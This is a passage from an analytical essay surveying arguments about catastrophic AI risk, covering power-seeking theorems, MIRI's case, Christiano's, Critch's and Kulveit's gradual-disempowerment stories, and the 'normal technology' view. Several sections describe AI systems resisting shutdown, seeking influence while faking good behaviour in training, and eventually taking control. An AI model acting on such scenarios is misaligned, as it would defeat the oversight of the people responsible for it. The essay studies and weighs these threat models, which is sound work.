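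How bad the result is depends on what the measure leaves out. At the extreme, the hospital still does some good in the third column but none in the last. The paperclip story is like the last column, because its measure leaves out everything people need to stay alive. The machine also has no fixed budget of 100 units, since it can take more from everyone else.

### Counting the goals that favour staying on

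A simple numerical example illustrates the claim that most goals favour survival. Suppose a machine can end up in one of four lasting states, and it is running in three of them and off in the fourth. Its goal makes one state the best, and each state is equally likely to be the best. Three in four possible goals then give the machine a reason to stay on, even if it has no fear of death, because it cannot achieve them while off. With 100 states, only one of which is off, the figure is 99%.

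Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They took any set of rewards and shuffled which state gets which reward, so they did not need to assume that every goal is equally likely. Suppose the four rewards are 3, 2, 1 and 0. There are 24 ways to assign them to the four states. Six put the 3 on being off, and the other 18 put it on one of the running states. They proved that, whatever rewards you start with, at least as many shuffles favour ending up somewhere else as favour ending up off. In Pac-Man, for example, most ways of scoring the game make it best not to die straight away, even though most of them look nothing like the real score.

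The shutdown result rests on several assumptions:

- The world has a finite number of states, and the agent has a finite number of possible actions.
- The agent acts in the best possible way for its rewards, which trained systems rarely do.
- It cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future, so rewards that it collects briefly along the way do not matter.
- Being off is a single state that it can never leave, and it could settle in at least one other state instead.
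- "Most" means most shuffles, with each shuffle counting equally.

Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers usually try to choose good rewards, so some shuffles are more likely than others in practice. They expected their main conclusions to hold more widely, and Turner later extended the results to many agents that do not act optimally. They also conjectured, but did not prove, that such agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

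The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, showed that the count depends heavily on how one describes being off. He replaced the single off state with "Dreamland", a large set of connected states that the machine can never leave and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. Replacing the off state in the four-state example with seven dream states would give ten states in all, and seven goals in ten would favour Dreamland. If the count predicts behaviour well, engineers could make a machine safe by offering it Dreamland. But if a clever machine would recognise that the dream states are all much the same, the count is a poor guide to what it will do. Either way, the theorem does not show that real machines will resist shutdown, though it does make it harder to argue that only a machine with humanlike instincts would have any reason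 to resist.

### From commercial incentives to a dangerous machine

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that AI companies are already on course to build something as dangerous as the paperclip maximiser. Their argument begins with commercial incentives. A program that spends weeks moving a firm's accounts to new software, dealing with every obstacle, is worth far more than one that only explains how to do it. According to MIRI, the leading companies are explicitly trying to build systems that pursue goals, and solving problems over long periods is "essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior".

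*Resources for Chapter 3*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses "wanting" to describe behaviour. A system wants something if it reliably steers the world towards a certain kind of outcome, anticipating obstacles and adapting as things change, whether or not it has feelings about that outcome.

A Lawfare review of the book explains the claim that AI is "grown, not crafted". Engineers arrange billions of numbers in a repeating structure, and a fairly simple procedure adjusts them over months of training. Nobody writes the system's goals into it. Training selects for good results, so it can favour any internal drive that produces them, including one that would lead to different results in new circumstances. An inner failure could therefore arise even at a company that asked only for useful work.

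Competition discourages caution. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* describes a race in which "the incentives are enormous, and the brakes are weak". A company that spends an extra year studying its system's goals may lose customers to one that does not, even though a mistake by either would harm everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

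That still leaves the question of why the agents' goals would be ruinous, since a product that visibly pursues its own ends is hard to sell. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has a version of the argument that deals with this. As Thorstad sets it out, it has six steps:

1. Powerful AI agents become possible and affordable.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. It is much harder to build aligned ones than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
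4. Some of the misaligned ones seek power over people.
5. The problem grows until humanity has lost all power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

A dangerous system can still sell if it looks attractive to customers. Customers will push companies to fix the faults they can see, but not faults that appear only when a system has far more power or faces a situation that nobody tested. Commercial incentives cannot show whether training leaves such faults, so researchers have to test real systems to find out.

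The number of steps also matters, because Carlsmith makes each step conditional on the ones before and multiplies their probabilities. If each step had an 80% chance, the chance of all six would be 26%. For the combined chance to reach 90%, the steps would have to average more than 98%. MIRI's estimate therefore makes sense only if the later steps follow almost automatically once someone builds a superintelligence.

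One disputed step is from skill to wanting. The essay *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* treats the two as more or less the same fact. A commenter objected that a system can be good at working out which action would produce the most of X without wanting X, and may plan just as well for Y if asked. This objection is serious because such a planner takes its goals from its users. It could still do terrible damage if a user gave it a bad goal and let it act, but that would be an outer failure, and more careful instructions would help.

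### Useful to have, or worth pursuing?

Gallow's main objection is that Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence conflates two claims. Resources may be useful to almost any agent, but it does not follow that almost any agent would try to get them, because trying means giving up other things. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many of his aims, but he isn't trying to become one, since he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, a superintelligence that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to develop new technology or hoard resources first, because that would delay the milk.

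To test the second claim, Gallow imagined a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are drawn at random, with no outcome more likely than any other to please her. He proved that in a single choice between any two options, she is as likely to prefer one as the other. In more complicated cases, he found that she tends to favour actions that leave less to chance, to keep her current desires, and to choose actions that give her more choices later. He found no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence.

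The bias towards more choices resembles the result about staying on. Suppose Sia must take one of ten prizes, offered one a day. Nine of her ten possible plans begin with waiting, so random desires will usually favour waiting. But Gallow shows that this bias can work against survival. In his example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which gives her the same choice again if she lives. Many more plans begin with roulette, so under some of his assumptions random desires make her much more likely to play.

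Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to say either. Similarly, Sia might be slightly more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, but still very unlikely to exterminate humanity.

Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that nobody will draw an AI's desires at random. On their account, training selects for agents that pursue results in the world over long periods, and resources are more useful to such an agent than to one that might care about anything. Gallow's model also allows Sia to care about her actions for their own sake, so she might dislike taking over the world. He defends this because real agents can have such preferences, and a machine that loves calculating pi might not want to stop in order to conquer anyone. Yudkowsky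 and Soares's reply has some force, but it depends on what training does. The danger would then no longer follow from the nature of intelligence, and assessing it would require the kind of empirical work that Gallow recommends.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that the claim that power is useful for most goals has at least some truth, but may be of limited help in predicting what an agent will do. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

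### Robbing a bank for the money

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that agents may pursue power, but asks how much of it they would pursue. He hopes to be paid every month because money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Very few people want to rule the world. The argument for catastrophe has to show that many AI agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

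Slight misalignment would not be enough to cause a catastrophe. A machine that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned by most definitions, but no threat to anyone. Thorstad argues that a machine would be dangerous if it cared far too little about whether it disempowered people, or if it valued some other goal so much that the goal outweighed everything else. He thinks the usual examples of misaligned programs fall well short of either, and that many of them involve very simple systems.

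He also doubts that an advanced system would misunderstand its instructions so badly. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he described as far from the best, to imagine that it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly. When he suggested giving everyone tumours, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence against Russell's story, in which the machine takes an order too literally, but much weaker evidence against an inner failure. The orthogonality thesis implies that a machine could understand what people want and still pursue a different goal, and such a machine might have good reason to give the right answers.

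Thorstad argues, against Turner and colleagues, that we learn little about how an agent will behave by shuffling its values. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If the values he puts on the two were swapped, he would become a robber, but it doesn't follow that he nearly became one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more shuffles in which he is a criminal, without making him any more dangerous. He thinks the same holds for a machine with a reasonable ability to learn values and reasonably good training data.

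I would be wrong to treat that last point as settled, of course, if training were as unreliable as Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

### Goals with limits

The paperclip maximiser's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and much of the danger comes from that goal having no limit. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that an AI might want power, but not enough to destroy humanity for it. They compare it to a nation-state, which may seek power without obliterating every competitor, perhaps because it gives some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

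A machine with a modest concern for people might still harm them if it stood to gain an enormous amount by doing so. It might also keep them safe and comfortable but never again let them decide anything important, which could still be an existential catastrophe.

Setting a target is also harder than it looks. A machine with the goal of making exactly 1,000 paperclips always has something left to do if it tries to make the chance of success as high as possible. It can count the paperclips again, then build a better counting machine, then guard the pile. To make it stop, its designers would also have to limit the effort it uses or penalise effort. In Gallow's milk example, the words "as soon as possible" do this, because every extra precaution causes a delay.

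Many buyers would be happy with limits like these. Someone who orders milk wants it delivered quickly and cheaply, and has no use for a robot that spends the afternoon securing the supply chain. But investors rarely decide that they have made enough money, and there is no obvious point at which an army's advantage over an enemy is large enough. Developers have the least reason to build in a stopping point when the customer always wants more.

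## Gradual loss of control: catastrophe from ordinary competition

The paperclip story needs one machine that can defeat everyone else. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems try to do what people intend, argued that failure would probably look different. He imagined a world in which companies and governments already use AI widely. His story has a slow part and a sudden part. He thought very fast progress would bring events closer to the traditional picture, with the same problems arising inside one laboratory instead of across the world.

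### Getting what you measure

The slow part begins with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. If you want Bob to vote for Alice, you can try many messages, count which ones work and send more of those. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is much harder, because you can't quickly measure whether you have succeeded. Machine learning works by trial and error on a huge scale, so Christiano expected it to help far more with persuading Bob than with informing him.

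Institutions face the same problem. A police force can reduce reported crime by preventing crime or by discouraging people from reporting it. Christiano expected that as AI got better at improving the figures, police forces would end up hiding their failures and suppressing complaints, and companies would manipulate customers and capture their regulators. He also expected investors to own more and more on paper while their advisers misled them about what their money was achieving.

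In this scenario, which Christiano called "going out with a whimper", people would notice some of what was happening, choose better measures and ban the worst abuses. Christiano expected that to work for a while. Eventually the economy would become too complicated for people to repair by thinking about it, and they would need AI for the repairs too. That AI would also be working towards something easy to measure. Some countries might slow down sharply, but they would fall behind economically and militarily. Well-informed people would disagree about whether anything was wrong, because for a time most people really would be getting richer.

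Measures have often failed under pressure, as in Winner's example of college entrance tests. Christiano had no comparable evidence that people would run out of ways to fix failing measures, and without that step he describes a serious nuisance rather than a catastrophe.

### Machines that seek influence

The sudden part involves the kind of inner failure that worries Yudkowsky. A system that sought influence for its own sake would have reason to score well in training, because developers give more work to systems that do. It would therefore score the same as a system that aimed only to do its job. Testing for good character might not help, since the tests would also reward systems that only appeared to have it. Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, but he found it very plausible that it would do so by default.

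At first these systems would be useful, earning money for their owners and giving sensible advice, so people would consult them more. There might be occasional scandals, such as an automated company taking its customers' money and disappearing. If people dealt with small failures promptly, they might never see a failure alarming enough to justify an expensive response.

Meanwhile, society would come to depend on so many automated systems that it could not recover if many failed at once. Christiano thought this failure would probably come during a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster. A few systems would go wrong, and the disruption would push others into situations their training had not covered. Influence-seeking systems would then gain more from controlling the aftermath than from continuing to cooperate. He called this "going out with a bang", although he also described a quiet version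 in which military leaders issue an order and nobody carries it out.

By that stage, people could not simply go back to the old arrangements. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Christiano compared the AI systems to 100 billion employees to whom people had delegated all the work. People would have no other workforce, and this one would be strong enough to stop them from dismissing it.

### The production web

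The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, told several stories in which humanity dies out although no single person or machine is to blame. In the first, technology companies sell software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. The software turns out to do nearly all of a manager's job, including some tactful work such as settling quarrels between staff, and companies that don't use it fall behind.

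Firms that are mostly automated, in construction, property, materials and utilities, begin to trade with one another, and robotic factories make almost anything they need. This "production web" can soon run without outside help. Within a few years most of its firms have replaced all their human workers, who leave with very generous retirement packages.

Goods are cheap and plentiful, so it is hard to show in court that the companies have harmed anyone. Their own board members cannot tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time people are certain that something is wrong, they depend on the companies for their basic needs and cannot shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not.

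Critch then changed the details, but the ending was the same each time. In one version, software replaces the engineers before it replaces the managers. In another, regulators try harder and demand regular reports on what the companies are spending and why. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, their economies boom, and stricter countries have to follow or lose importance.

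Critch called this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. A group of friends walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. Different people may lead at different times, and anyone who wanders off will hurry to catch up. Persuading the whole group to eat somewhere else can be easier than persuading one person to leave. For the same reason, Critch thought that correcting or shutting down a particular AI system might not be enough, and that people would also have to reduce the pressure to compete.

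Readers soon objected that if the software running a company did what its shareholders wanted, it would presumably warn them that the oxygen was running out. They also argued that keeping people alive would cost a rich, automated economy very little. Critch replied that boards would cancel the meetings that kept the software in line with their wishes, because the meetings slowed the company down and its rivals had stopped holding them. All the boards would prefer everyone to slow down, but they would fail to agree to do so. He accepted that supporting people would be cheap in the long run, but thought that companies that ignored human values would win the early race.

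This explains well how owners could lose touch with what they own, but it explains extinction less well, because extinction requires the companies' early lead to last until nobody can make them spend even a little on keeping people alive.

### What a small advantage does over time

The early race doesn't need a dramatic winner. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect that companies with strict human oversight will find it hard to compete with companies that hand most decisions to AI. To see how this could work, imagine two firms of equal size. The first requires a person to approve its decisions and grows by 5% a year. The second does not, and grows by 8%. After n years, the second firm's share of their combined business is:

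1.08ⁿ / (1.05ⁿ + 1.08ⁿ)

If both firms start at a size of 100, the results are:

| Years | Firm with human approval | Firm without | Second firm's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 10 | 163 | 216 | 57% |
| 20 | 265 | 466 | 64% |
| 50 | 1,147 | 4,690 | 80% |
| 100 | 13,150 | 219,976 | 94% |

The first firm never shrinks, and after 50 years it is more than 11 times its original size. Its managers could reasonably think their policy had served them well. Yet human approval now covers a fifth of the business, down from half at the start, even though nobody has abolished it.

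These growth rates are invented, and three percentage points is a large gap to sustain for half a century. Human approval might pay for itself by catching expensive mistakes. If the second firm made one error every ten years that cost it 30% of its business, it would grow more slowly than the first. However, the example leaves out investors, who would probably move their money to the faster firm and widen the gap.

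A law requiring both firms to keep human approval would leave their shares equal. But countries also compete, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some of them give up the economic benefits of AI, the most powerful economies may end up being those whose people have the least influence.

### Why institutions have needed people

Competition explains why firms would hand over decisions, but not why people would be badly off as a result. People have some direct control over institutions through voting and shopping, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions also serve people because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. The importance of this dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

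Farmers, drivers and baristas supply a cup of coffee because the customer can pay, and the customer can usually pay because somebody needs their work. Kulveit and colleagues report that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and that about 60% of national income had gone to labour for more than a century. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to move to others. A calculator did the arithmetic, for example, but someone still had to know which sums to do. AI may eventually be able to work out which sums are needed as well as do them.

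People may also lose their economic value before AI can do their jobs. If students expect AI to take over accountancy, they have less reason to study it, and firms have less reason to train them. The resulting shortage of accountants gives firms another reason to automate.

People could live on dividends or government payments instead of wages, but owning assets may not protect them for long. Kulveit and colleagues cite the blogger Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a very strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

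Governments have also traditionally needed educated workers and willing soldiers, which has encouraged them to build schools and extend political rights. A state that could raise its money by taxing AI companies would have less reason to please its voters. Automated forces would remove a check that exists even on dictators, whose police and soldiers can refuse an order or stand aside during an uprising.

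Military competition makes automation hard to resist. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that commanders will conclude that faster and possibly cheaper AI systems should replace human operators, and that failing to adopt them may look irresponsible. As military operations become more complicated, people will find it harder to supervise them properly.

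Elections might continue throughout. Politicians would still officially make the decisions, but they would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law was.

### Culture without an audience

The argument about culture is less familiar. Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs, customs and stories as things that spread from person to person and compete for attention. Harmful ones can spread too, but the damage has been limited because a belief that ruined its believers tended to die out with them. AI systems can now write stories and talk to people about them. If AI systems also became much of the audience, an idea could spread widely without benefiting people.

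Kulveit and colleagues give an early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody and manipulative personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text became part of the training data for later models. Models from other companies could then slip into similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting. This is decent evidence that a pattern can spread through AI systems, but Sydney did little harm, people noticed it, and companies now usually adjust their products to prevent it.

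People might enjoy the new culture. Kulveit and colleagues compare humanity's possible future to the present situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever, even though their cultures are now marginal in the countries where they live.

Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, adds that losing control of culture may be harder to notice than losing a job or a meaningful vote, because people judge their culture by values they learned from it. If AI gradually changed those values, people might feel they had changed their own minds and see no reason to object. Sahoo describes three ways this could happen: AI could make more of what people read and watch, choose more of what reaches them, and replace more of the friends, teachers and therapists who help them work out what they believe.

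This helps explain why people might not resist, but it is difficult to test. Contentment could mean that AI serves people well or that it has shaped their preferences to fit what it provides. The change would also probably reach some people more slowly than others, so parents, religious minorities and foreigners might still notice what others had missed.

AI could similarly influence the results of people's work while they still had jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If those teams were more efficient but the AI distorted the values in their work, important work could drift away from what people want, perhaps without any unusual change in employment figures.

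### Why the other institutions might not help

Kulveit and colleagues do not think that voters can rely on the government to step in if companies stop serving people, because companies also lobby the governments that regulate them. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape public policy and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing people with AI would have similar reasons to influence politics and culture, and growing resources to do so.

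Fixing the problem in one part of society could also move it to another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, it would solve the immediate problem of poverty. But citizens who used to fund the state would now depend on it, which would shift power from them to the government. Asking the state to protect human culture from AI carries a similar risk, because the state would have more say over what people read and hear.

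All of this can happen without any AI system seeking power. Companies want profits, governments want an advantage over their rivals, and some people want a patient companion. They can all get what they want by using more AI. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process, although they think people can still intervene.

Short-sighted government could make a rescue even harder. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a scenario in which AI systems direct officials' attention to whatever is most vivid and upsetting. Governments spend their emergency funds on one crisis after another and reassign the analysts who were working on prevention. Experts in long-term problems get tired of the interruptions and leave. Eventually governments can no longer judge or challenge their AI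 systems' recommendations, and the systems keep applying the values that people gave them decades earlier.

Loss of skill is a useful addition to the argument, because even if voters noticed the problem and elected a government that wanted to take back control, it might have nobody left who knew how to do the work. In Sahoo's simulation, governments pass the point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 years if they adopt some common safeguards. These estimates depend on equations Sahoo chose, so they illustrate the argument but are not evidence for it.

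### The perfect storm

Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk has a more violent ending. Her main example is a thought experiment about the year 2040, which she calls "the perfect storm MISTER" after the harms that converge in it:

- **Manipulation:** AI assistants and fake videos have polluted public debate so badly that rational discussion is nearly impossible.
- **Insecurity:** criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids, while small laboratories use AI to design more dangerous germs.
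- **Surveillance and lost trust:** democracies watch their citizens much as dictatorships do, and people censor themselves.
- **Economic trouble:** automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth.
- **Rights violations:** constant monitoring and unfair profiling have become routine.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets. Riots break out among people who no longer trust the news or their governments, and countries busy with their own emergencies cannot organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

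The attack alone would not have caused this. Kasirzadeh thinks decisive and accumulative catastrophes also spread differently. A superintelligent system's influence would reach everywhere and meet no effective resistance, whereas the damage in her scenario spreads along particular routes, and each new problem makes the next one harder to fix.

She answers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is much more closely connected, as COVID-19 showed when it disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic supports her claim that a crisis could spread around the world, but it is much weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since most economies recovered. A permanent collapse would require something more, such as the loss of knowledge or resources that survivors would need to rebuild.

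### Must there be a decisive moment?

Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to climate change in reply to Ord, who defines a catastrophe as a single decisive event. Each greenhouse gas emission is trivial, but the total may change the climate irreversibly. She points out that Ord himself has contrasted the sudden danger of nuclear war with gradual climate change. In her view, nobody had drawn that contrast for existential risks from AI.

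Ord could reply that her story has a decisive moment, the day the power fails. But a healthier society would have survived the same attack, so anyone who studied only that day would miss most of what went wrong. Ord's definition is harder to apply to gradual disempowerment, which may never have such a day. There might still be a last date on which people could have reversed the process. One could call that the decisive moment, but nothing remarkable has to happen then, and people might not be able to identify the date even afterwards.

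### Does the AI have to be misaligned?

Both halves of Christiano's story describe what happens if researchers fail to make AI systems try to do what people intend. In the slow half, the systems pursue poor measures of what people want, and in the sudden half, some of them seek influence. In Critch's story, companies drift from their owners' wishes, though partly because the owners stopped checking. Kasirzadeh's scenario relies mainly on misuse, accidents and bad policy. Kulveit and colleagues go furthest, arguing that people could lose control even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked.

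Carl Shulman, another AI researcher, was more hopeful about AI that mostly does what people want. In the comments on Christiano's essay, he argued that people would immediately use such AI to build better-aligned AI, and would largely reverse problems like social media that manipulates users for clicks. But a loyal AI adviser that warned the head of the cautious firm it was losing ground might also have to tell her that the surest remedy she could carry out alone was to drop human approval. To keep human approval without losing ground, she would need an agreement with her competitors, and good advice would help only if they could reach one and enforce it. If they could, aligned AI might be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment, so the disagreement is partly about politics.

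### Ruin, or comfort without influence?

Critch's story ends in extinction and Kasirzadeh's in collapse. Kulveit and colleagues allow for a range of endings, which they divide into relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people remain wealthy and may become wealthier, but their share of influence keeps shrinking. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to feed and house themselves in an economy that is rich by the usual measures.

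The two firms show how relative disempowerment could become absolute. The cautious firm can buy far more of anything the economy learns to make in larger quantities, but not more land, because the supply is fixed. If the firms divided a country's land in proportion to their size, the cautious firm's share would fall from 50% to 20% in 50 years and to 6% in a century. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI systems could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials in this way. Strong property rights or a guaranteed allowance would prevent this if somebody were still willing and able to enforce them.

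In a 2024 statement that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch estimated a 50% chance, on top of other risks, that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result. He thought most of that danger lay between 2030 and 2040. This is a personal estimate, and the production web does not by itself justify such a high figure.

Comfortable disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe only if it were permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) requires both that people have lost any meaningful say in where civilisation is going and that they have no realistic way of ever getting it back. A society that let machines run almost everything but could still take back control would not meet the second condition.

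### A slow decline with a sudden end

Many readers took the slow half of Christiano's essay to describe a world in which people become irrelevant but live on. Shulman complained that this picture was misleading, because AI systems with the wrong goals would eventually control the armies and could take whatever they wanted. Christiano largely agreed. He expected a robot takeover soon after people lost the ability to steer society, perhaps within a year or so, because technology would be advancing extremely fast by then. He had focused on the slow part because it contained the last chances to prevent the disaster.

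Shulman doubted that the middle stage could last. He thought people would either keep enough control to fix the problems or lose nearly all of it. His view depends on AI improving very quickly. But *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, observes that gradual accounts also tend to assume uninterrupted progress.

Gradual disempowerment can reach its end without a takeover, but it would make one easier. An AI system that sought power would have to do much less to take over a country that had already automated its army, tax office and newspapers.

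## The view that AI is an ordinary technology shaped by companies

The scenarios so far depend on AI becoming powerful enough to defeat people, or useful enough to replace them in most of what they do. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt both. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to do so. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, not because they think it is unimportant. Other sceptics go further and argue that profit-seeking companies are already paperclip maximisers.

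### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable. But they argue that after a new method is invented, someone has to turn it into a product, people have to start using the product, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Something different limits how fast each stage can happen. Narayanan's slides on the essay illustrate the stages with software. Large language models are the invention and an AI code editor is the product. Early adopters use it to make simple apps, and full adaptation might mean software tailored to each person.

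One limit is safety. The American company Epic sold hospitals a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the clues it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which does not help a doctor who has not yet recognised the condition. Such errors are hard to find in complicated models. Narayanan and Kapoor found that organisations trying to predict crime or child abuse mostly still use simple, decades-old statistical methods.

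Practice also takes longer in the real world. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars needed more than two decades because each round of practice took place on real roads.

The slowest changes are often in how people organise their work. Electricity did little to raise productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came when factory owners redesigned whole buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

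### Control as a choice about deployment

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a machine like the one in the paperclip story would ever get power. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, they argue, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before they trusted it with a factory.

Companies would also have many ways to limit an AI system. They could give it only the access its task requires, which security engineers call least privilege. They could audit it before use, monitor it afterwards and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically when something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of supervision to make up a growing share of human work, much as factory workers now spend part of their time watching over machines.

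Like Thorstad's experiment with GPT-4o, this argument gives reason to doubt that a machine would take orders too literally, but much weaker reason to doubt that one would behave well only until it had enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem" and point out that testers can examine a system's internals. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to their essay, accepts that AI may spread slowly but rejects the claim that controlling it needs no technical breakthrough.

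Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the market to reward caution. They point to self-driving cars, where Uber had to sell its unit, its rival Cruise lost its licence, and the more cautious Waymo pulled ahead. Zwetsloot and Dafoe drew nearly the opposite lesson from Uber's fatal crash, using it to show how competition can make engineers careless. Both can be right, because the punishment came after the accidents. Markets and regulators can respond to a crash that people survive and can trace to a company, but they could not respond to a successful takeover by an AI system. They may also fail to respond to lesser harms. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this has largely been the case with social media, where it is hard to prove what caused what.

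Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Kulveit and colleagues on one point, that if a person has to approve every decision, the approval will become a rubber stamp or the company will lose out to a less careful rival. They expect looser kinds of supervision to survive because badly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes. That would keep companies in control of their machines, but the public could still lose influence over the companies. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, although the pressure to hand over decisions may be hardest to resist in armies.

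They do expect serious harm, including greater inequality, mass surveillance and damage to democracy. They compare this to Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, but her scenario relies heavily on attackers, whereas their concern is "simply about the current path of capitalism". They think such harms are unlikely to be existential. Their main precedent is the Industrial Revolution, whose harsh working conditions provoked socialist movements. This precedent is only partly reassuring, because workers could strike when factory owners needed them, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will end that need.

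### What Narayanan and Kapoor have revised

Narayanan and Kapoor published their first substantial update, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, in September 2025. It restated their main claim, that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. On a smaller point, they wrote that they had been wrong to attribute the feeling that AI was arriving unusually fast to a cognitive bias. New capabilities reach everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them, even if most then change their habits slowly.

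In a footnote they accepted that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if anyone achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which in turn design better ones. In the main text they said that the AI community was nowhere close to this. They also argued that recursive self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because a better design cannot remove obstacles outside the machine.

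The next change came in May 2026, after the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI really was normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's view of jobs but was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. They replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), which separated two arguments that readers had tended to treat as one. Their economic forecast depends on organisations being slow to adopt AI, but their view of misuse cannot, because a criminal can use AI to attack a hospital without waiting for organisations to adopt it. They accepted that AI might give attackers the advantage for a time, but still preferred stronger defences to drastic controls.

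In a July lecture to machine learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He thought people should take that possibility seriously, but that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. The core of the theory is unchanged, but its main condition is now that no such discontinuity occurs, a possibility the original essay barely discussed.

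So it matters whether AI can do AI research. In August Narayanan and Kapoor published an essay whose title says that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research and cites early evidence from two case studies. Two case studies are weak evidence for a claim about such a fast-moving field.

### Forecasts that were too slow

People who expected AI itself to improve slowly have a poor record over the past two years. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with what had happened over 18 months. He found that superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but also underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

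Todd himself underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

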